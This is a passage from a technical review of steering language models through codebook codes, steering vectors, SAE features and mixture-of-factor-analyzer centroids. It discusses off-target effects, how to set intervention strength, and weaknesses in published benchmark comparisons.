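The sum of eight different codes, each of length $L$, has length about $2.8L$ if the codes are at right angles and $5L$ if each pair has cosine similarity $c = 0.3$, while the sum of eight copies of one code has length $8L$. Later blocks rescale the hidden state before using it, so one oversized contribution makes the others relatively smaller.

Replacing one code out of eight is milder, but it can also produce a set that the codebook would never select. In the earlier four-code example, the operator replaced $c_4 = (0.7, 0.7)$ with $c_2 = (0, 1)$, leaving the pair $c_1 = (1, 0)$ and $c_2$. No activation could select that pair, because $c_4$ lies between the two codes and is always closer to the activation than at least one of them. Real codebooks for attention heads have 64 dimensions and so allow far more combinations, but a sum of learned codes may still be one the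 network could not have produced.

A combination of codes can be new without causing problems. Training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of eight, so new sets must come up often in ordinary text. The model presumably handles them because smaller groups of the same codes appeared together in training. A codebook of 10,000 has only about 50 million possible pairs, and each set of eight contains 28 of them. Forcing one code pairs it with the other seven. If the dragon code often appeared beside those seven in training, the later layers have been trained on similar input, but they probably haven't if the seven usually occur in text about tax law.

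The code may also be active at the wrong tokens. Even a topic code is normally off at some tokens of a passage, but the operator forces it on at all of them. Attention heads can then read the code from tokens where it would normally be off, which might be part of why the steered stories are incoherent.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence on whether a bottleneck limits the damage from steering. Its transformers keep only a few active features at the input of every MLP block. The features vary in strength, and their directions come from a formula instead of training, so they are not codes. As steering grew stronger, fluency fell much less than in an ordinary transformer with a similar prediction loss. The best score for expressing the concept was also higher, at about 0.23 compared with 0.18.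 Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard unusual parts of the steered state. But at the larger of the two model sizes, reaching the same ability as an ordinary transformer took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much training compute.

Codebooks could similarly protect a model, because a later codebook can completely erase a small disturbance. In the four-code example, (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.2) gave the same output. A slightly larger disturbance may switch a code and change the output abruptly. In Tamkin and colleagues' models, the forced change also travels along the residual stream, which has no codebook to filter it.

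A code can still affect several behaviours even if the later layers were trained with it, just as a feature for gender bias also affected age bias. In Dynamic Latent Routing, for instance, replacing one code improved answers in biology and made them worse in physics.

### Measuring the side effects of codes

Tamkin and colleagues didn't measure off-target effects, but they have released their models, so other researchers could. Those researchers would need to run the codebook model with the topic codes on, with them off, and with the same number of random codes forced in the same heads. They should also add a steering vector to the ordinary finetuned model, at a strength that makes it bring up the topic as often as the codes do.

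These models weren't trained to answer questions, so next-token accuracy is a suitable test of unrelated ability. It could be measured on Wikipedia articles about chemistry or medieval history, with the football codes on and then off. Any loss in accuracy with the codes on would be due to the intervention, separate from any loss caused by adding codebooks to the model. Some loss is likely, since making "football" more probable leaves less probability for other words. The useful comparison is with the loss caused by a steering vector that produces the same amount of text about football.

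A separate language model could measure fluency by calculating the perplexity of the generated passages. Perplexity isn't enough on its own, because endlessly repeated text becomes easy to predict and can get a good score. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also tracks repetition, and finds that both measures get sharply worse when steering goes beyond its chosen strength. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repetition score. In its simplest form, this is the share of words in a passage that occur more than once, so "The dragon saw the dragon" scores 4 out of 5. Ordinary text also repeats words like "the", so researchers should compare passages of the same length.

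Yao and colleagues also found that some SAE features cause repetition when turned up, while others at the same strength don't. Repetition could therefore come from just one of the 18 video game codes, and testing each code individually would show whether it does.

Counting every topic's words in every set of passages, as suggested earlier, would measure spillover between topics. The word lists would need fixing first, because "tv" on the movie list also matches "mtv" on the song list. With only 40 passages, a rise in an unrelated topic from 2.5% to 10% is a change from one passage to four, which could easily be chance. Detecting such a rise reliably would take at least 160 passages with the codes on and 160 with them off.

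## How can the strength of an intervention be set?

The operator sets the strength of a steering vector by choosing a value for α. Any value is possible, but in published tests, finding a good one has required more than a hundred generated texts per concept. A code has a fixed length, so forcing it involves no α. But the operator still chooses how many codes to force, in which heads and layers, and at which tokens. These choices also change the strength, and researchers have barely studied their effects.

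### Why α is hard to guess

Doubling α doesn't usually double the effect. Suppose the operator adds a vector near the end of the network, and each unit of α raises the model's score for "dragon" by 2. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so each unit multiplies the odds of "dragon" by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the odds start at 1 in 10,000, the probability grows like this:

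| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dragon" | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 23% | 69% | 94% |

An operator reading the output would notice almost no change over the first two or three units, but after three more, the model writes "dragon" nearly every time. Subramani's vector for positive reviews likewise had no visible effect until α passed a threshold. Operators usually add vectors at earlier layers, where the remaining blocks can distort this curve, so they have to find its shape by experiment.

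The scale of α is also arbitrary, because it depends on the vector's length and on how large the model's hidden states are. Wu and colleagues dealt with this in AxBench by giving most of their directions a length of 1 and setting

$$\alpha = \text{factor} \times m,$$

where $m$ is the direction's strongest activation on a set of texts. If the strongest activation for dragons is 50, a factor of 0.4 gives an α of 20. For a direction whose strongest activation is 200, the same factor gives 80. For SAE features, they took $m$ from Neuronpedia. When they calculated it from their own texts instead, the average score changed only from 0.165 to 0.152, so the source of $m$ doesn't seem to matter much.

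This scaling may explain why the simple trained vector averaged only 0.026 on AxBench. The vector is trained with a coefficient of 1, so its length already gives the right strength. If Wu and colleagues multiplied it by a factor and by its strongest activation, as their description implies, they could easily have added far too much. With a strongest activation of 50, even a factor of 0.2 would give ten times the strength used in training. The one example they print for this method, which uses a factor of 0.2, is gibberish.

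### More of the concept, less of the answer

Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for each method and plotted the ratings at each one. As the factor rose, every method became steadily worse at answering the request. The concept rating generally kept rising with the factor in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so raising the factor beyond a certain point gave less of the concept as well as a worse answer. ReFT-r1 had the best trade-off, with the highest concept rating for any given level of success in answering the request.

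Relevance falls steadily as α grows, probably because later blocks rescale each hidden state after the vector is added. The original state holds the information about the request, and a larger vector leaves it a smaller share of the rescaled sum. Suppose the original state has length 10 and is at right angles to a vector of length 1. The original state makes up half of the squared length of the sum when α is 10, a tenth when α is 30, and about a hundredth when α is 100.

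The difference between layers is harder to explain. A vector added in a late layer passes through few remaining blocks, so it affects the scores for words almost directly. The model can then keep producing words about the concept even after its sentences become incoherent. AxBench tells its judge to ignore grammar and coherence when rating the concept, so such text can still get a high concept rating. When the vector is added in an earlier layer, many more blocks process the distorted hidden state, and the output may no longer resemble the concept.

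A set of printed answers shows how narrow the useful range can be. Wu and colleagues asked the larger Gemma model to explain natural selection while steering it with ReFT-r1 towards descriptions of enjoyable experiences. At a factor of 0.2, the model compares natural selection to a playground where children have different skills, which is a normal explanation without the concept. At 1.0, it describes a meadow full of colourful birds whose calls bring joy, and connects the scene to evolution. At 1.2, it writes about laughter and picnics and never gets to natural selection. (The ratings printed beside the answers at 0.2 and 1.2 are identical, which must be a mistake.)

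The same factor also has different effects with different methods. With an SAE feature for the same concept, a factor of 4.0 still gave a fluent answer, but the answer described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees.

### Searching for a good value

The best factor varied across concepts even after scaling. Wu and colleagues tested 14 factors on ten requests, so they needed 140 texts to choose the factor for each concept.

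Jørgensen and Hansen searched more thoroughly, clamping each SAE feature at 20 strengths, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, and generating 20 answers at each. That is 400 answers per feature, or 20,000 for the 50 features they kept from each forum. To avoid favoring strengths that scored well by chance, they repeatedly picked the best strength on three quarters of the requests and scored it on the rest. Prompting needed only 20 answers per feature, because it has no strength to tune.

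They write that AxBench used a single α for all features, and present their own search as an improvement. But AxBench's paper describes choosing α separately for each concept, so the two searches differ less than they suggest. A more thorough search also seems to have contributed little to their better scores. When they steered with random features that kept their Neuronpedia labels, presumably using their same search, the results were close to AxBench's. Their gains must have come mostly from choosing and labelling the features well.

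Lowering the strength doesn't always make the effect milder, so a low setting may not be safer, at least with clamping. When Wu and colleagues clamped SAE features instead of adding them, they found it odd that low settings had much the same effect as high ones. Both made the concept more prominent and the answers less relevant. Clamping also scored 0.088 on average, about half as much as adding.

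### What is left to tune with codes

Tamkin and colleagues point out that a single code has no magnitude to tune. They report no search over magnitudes in their topic experiments, where one standard procedure produced a clear effect for most topics.

But other choices can make the intervention stronger or weaker:

- **Codes:** the operator can force all of a topic's codes or only some of them.
- **Copies:** a code can fill one of a head's eight places or all of them.
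- **Heads and layers:** on TokFSM, forcing a state code in one MLP layer did far less than forcing state codes in several.
- **Tokens:** the operator can force codes throughout the text, at some tokens, or only until the topic appears.

With 18 codes for video games, an operator could force any of $2^{18} - 1 = 262{,}143$ sets, which is far more than the number of α values in a typical search and too many to test. It would be more practical to measure each code's effect separately, rank the codes, and force more of them until the topic is strong enough. This gives up to 18 settings, although the combined effect of several codes may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

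Forcing the codes at only some of the tokens might give finer control. For example, suppose that forcing the dragon codes gives each token a 1% chance of being "dragon", and that without forcing the chance is close to zero. In a story of 100 tokens, the chance of at least one dragon is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If the operator forces the codes at only half of the tokens, the chance falls to 39%. In practice the change would probably be smaller, because attention can carry the effect of a forced code to later tokens. This method would also change only how often the topic comes up, so the operator could get fewer dragons, but not necessarily a story that is only slightly about dragons.

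### Does overwriting more codes have a bigger effect?

The topic experiments allow a rough check. Each attention head in the Wikipedia model has eight slots for codes, and the one-code version overwrites one slot per topic code. With 18 football codes in 8 heads, for example, it overwrites 18 of the 64 slots in those heads.

| Topic | Slots overwritten | Share | Rise in passages with a topic word |
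|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 18 of 32 | 56% | 52.5 points |
| Movie | 12 of 40 | 30% | 15 points |
| Football | 18 of 64 | 28% | 40 points |
| Song | 17 of 88 | 19% | 12.5 points |

The topics with the largest and smallest shares also had the largest and smallest rises, respectively. But football had a much larger rise than movies despite its slightly smaller share. Four topics are also too few to establish a pattern. If the rises were ordered at random, they would match the order of the shares at least this well one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders).

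The topics also differ in other ways. Movie and song words were already fairly common without steering, which left less room for a rise. Some word lists are broader than others. The printed examples also start from different prompts, with "The war was fought" for video games and football, "The novel was published" for movies, and "The team won" for songs. The number of codes is also a poor guide to the size of the rise. Video games, football and songs had 18, 18 and 17 codes but very different rises. In the children's story model, dragons and flowers had eight codes each, with rises of 62.5 and 90 points.

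Comparing the two versions within each topic avoids most of these problems. The figure was 20 points higher with the all-codes version than with the one-code version for video games, and 47.5 to 52.5 points higher for the other three topics. This is good evidence that an operator can make forced codes act more strongly. The comparison doesn't show what made them stronger, because the all-codes version changes several things at once. It removes everything else the heads had selected, uses fewer different topic codes, and usually produces a longer vector.

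### Copies of a code as a hidden coefficient

As calculated earlier, the sum of eight copies of a code is almost three times as long as the sum of eight different codes at right angles, and the gap is smaller if the different codes resemble one another. The number of copies therefore acts as a coefficient in the all-codes version too. Tamkin and colleagues set it to 8, but an operator could choose any whole number from 1 to 8. If the operator puts $m$ copies of one code into a head and keeps $8 - m$ of the original codes, and all the different codes are at right angles, the output has length $\sqrt{m^2 + 8 - m}$. The table gives this length and the output's cosine similarity to the forced code, which is 1 when the head outputs only that code.

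| Copies | Length of output | Similarity to forced code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 1.00 |

Two copies would bring the output much closer to the forced code while hardly changing the output's length. Beyond four copies, adding more would mostly increase the length. Two or three copies might therefore capture much of the benefit of the all-codes version with less risk to the text, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report trying them. To test whether the extra length matters, one could force eight copies and then shrink the result to the head's usual length. If the topic appeared just as often, the extra length would be unnecessary.

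An operator could also multiply a code by a factor such as 1.5. This would give codes a continuous control like α, but the later layers have never received a code of that length, and the operator would again have to search for a good value.

### Can a code express a degree?

The disagreement about strength reflects two views of how a network should represent a feature. In steering vectors and SAEs, a feature is a direction, so a hidden state can lie a little or a long way along "happy". Tamkin and colleagues instead treat features as points, so a code for happiness either adds one particular vector or adds nothing.

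They point out that the meaning of a distance along a direction is often unclear. If a feature for sadness has a strength of 0.52, the text might be mildly sad, or the network might assign only a moderate probability to its being sad. Steering has the same ambiguity, since turning the feature up might make a story sadder or only make the model more likely to mention sadness. There is also no obvious strength at which a feature starts to count as present, and weak activations that researchers ignore can still carry information. A code that the network doesn't select contributes exactly zero, so it can't carry hidden information in this way.

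Many properties come in degrees, but a code is either on or off, so a single code can't express the difference between a lukewarm review and an ecstatic one. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern, and suggest that a network could activate several codes together or at nearby tokens, or use different codes for different levels. They also argue that the restriction can't be too damaging, because the codebook models predict text well.

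Their argument that the models' accuracy shows codes can express degrees is weak, because the MLP blocks in the models they steer have no codebooks. The blocks' continuous activations could carry the degrees that the codes leave out.

The suggested mechanisms are plausible, but an operator could use them only if the network had learned them. With separate codes for "pleased", "happy" and "overjoyed", the operator could make a story happier by switching from one code to the next. The published examples contain no such series. One code in the children's story model is active on "scared", "nervous" and "fearful", which differ in intensity, so this code doesn't separate the levels, though others might. A good test would be to force different numbers of sentiment codes and ask people to rank the resulting reviews from most negative to most positive. The topic experiments can't answer this because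 they only check whether a word appears.

The fixed length of a discrete code is an advantage for properties that don't come in degrees. For example, a TokFSM machine can't be slightly in state 18.

### Points with room around them

A hidden state can also have both a discrete and a continuous part. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use an older statistical method, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), to divide a model's hidden states into regions. Each region has a centre, called its centroid, and a few directions in which the hidden states around it vary most. The method describes a hidden state $x$ in region $j$ as

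$$x \approx \mu_j + W_j z$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centroid, the columns of $W_j$ are the region's directions, and the numbers in $z$ give the distance along each one. The choice of region is discrete, like a code, and $z$ is continuous.

MFAs were fitted to hidden states from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. Each MFA was trained on 100 million hidden states, and the language models were left unchanged. Some regions cover a broad theme, such as one whose centroid makes words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and whose separate directions correspond to fantasy, television and spy stories. Others are narrow, such as a region for the word "National", with one direction for sports leagues and another for committees and congresses.

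To steer, the operator moves the hidden state part of the way towards a centroid:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu = x + \alpha(\mu - x)$$

If the hidden state $x$ is (2, 1) and the centroid $\mu$ is (6, 5), an α of 0.5 moves $x$ to (4, 3), halfway to the centroid. A second hidden state at (10, 1) would move to (8, 3), so the distance between the two states shrinks from 8 to 4. An ordinary steering vector would have moved both states by the same amount in the same direction, leaving that distance unchanged. An α of 1 would put both states on the centroid and erase every difference between them.

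This gives α a natural scale, from no change at 0 to complete replacement at 1. Forcing a code completely replaces a codebook's output when $k = 1$. An operator of a codebook model could use the same formula to vary the strength of a forced code smoothly, by passing on $(1 - \alpha)c_{\text{old}} + \alpha c_{\text{new}}$. The output would then no longer be a code from the list, so the later layers might handle it less well.

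Shafran and colleagues still had to search for a suitable α, even with a natural scale. They generated eight texts at each of 14 values from 0.15 to 0.80. This range is much narrower than for SAE features, where they tried values from 0.4 to 100.

### How well the centroids steer

Shafran and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama with 250 centroids or features per method and layer, starting each text with "I think that". A judge rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. In Gemma, the median score with centroids was about twice the score with SAE features. In Llama, it was about a third higher, although centroids did poorly in the earlier layer. Centroids also beat differences in means in most settings. ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than centroids, and using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

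The researchers score each centroid or feature at its best value of α, without confirming the result on separate texts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. But this doesn't explain the centroids' lead over SAE features, because the researchers also tried each SAE feature in reverse, which gave it twice as many chances to score well.

A more important limitation is that the test had no request to answer. Moving towards a centroid shrinks everything specific to the current text, including information about what the user asked for. AxBench normally penalises irrelevant answers, but this version couldn't. The centroids did better because they expressed the concept more strongly, but their fluency was lower, at 0.84 to 0.95 out of 2 compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for SAE features. Their advantage might shrink or disappear on a test with real requests.

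In a smaller test on 100 centroids in Gemma, moving the hidden state towards the centroid scored 0.24, while adding the centroid to it scored 0.124. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a centroid works as a location and not as a direction. However, they added the centroids at the strengths they had used for SAE features. Unless they first shortened the centroids, most of those strengths would have been far too high, which could explain much of the gap. SAE features scored slightly better when added (0.195) than when the hidden state moved towards them (0.177), but this difference could easily be chance.

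These scores don't test the continuous part, because the benchmark used only centroids. The evidence for steering within a region is lists of words that each direction makes more likely. Nobody has shown that an operator can choose a region and then adjust the text by degrees inside it.

Another experiment does show that some information needs both parts. Shafran and colleagues used swapping tests from the MIB benchmark to find where a model stores a particular fact. For a place's continent, country or language, Gemma's centroids alone did as well as the full MFA, scoring 86% on continents, and so did a single set of directions with no regions. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the full MFA scored 80%, compared with 39% for centroids alone and 35% for a single set of directions.

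A codebook with $k = 1$ resembles the version with only centroids, so it might be good at forcing a continent and poor at forcing a position in a list. A larger $k$ lets a codebook combine codes to express finer differences, but a single forced code then controls less of the result.
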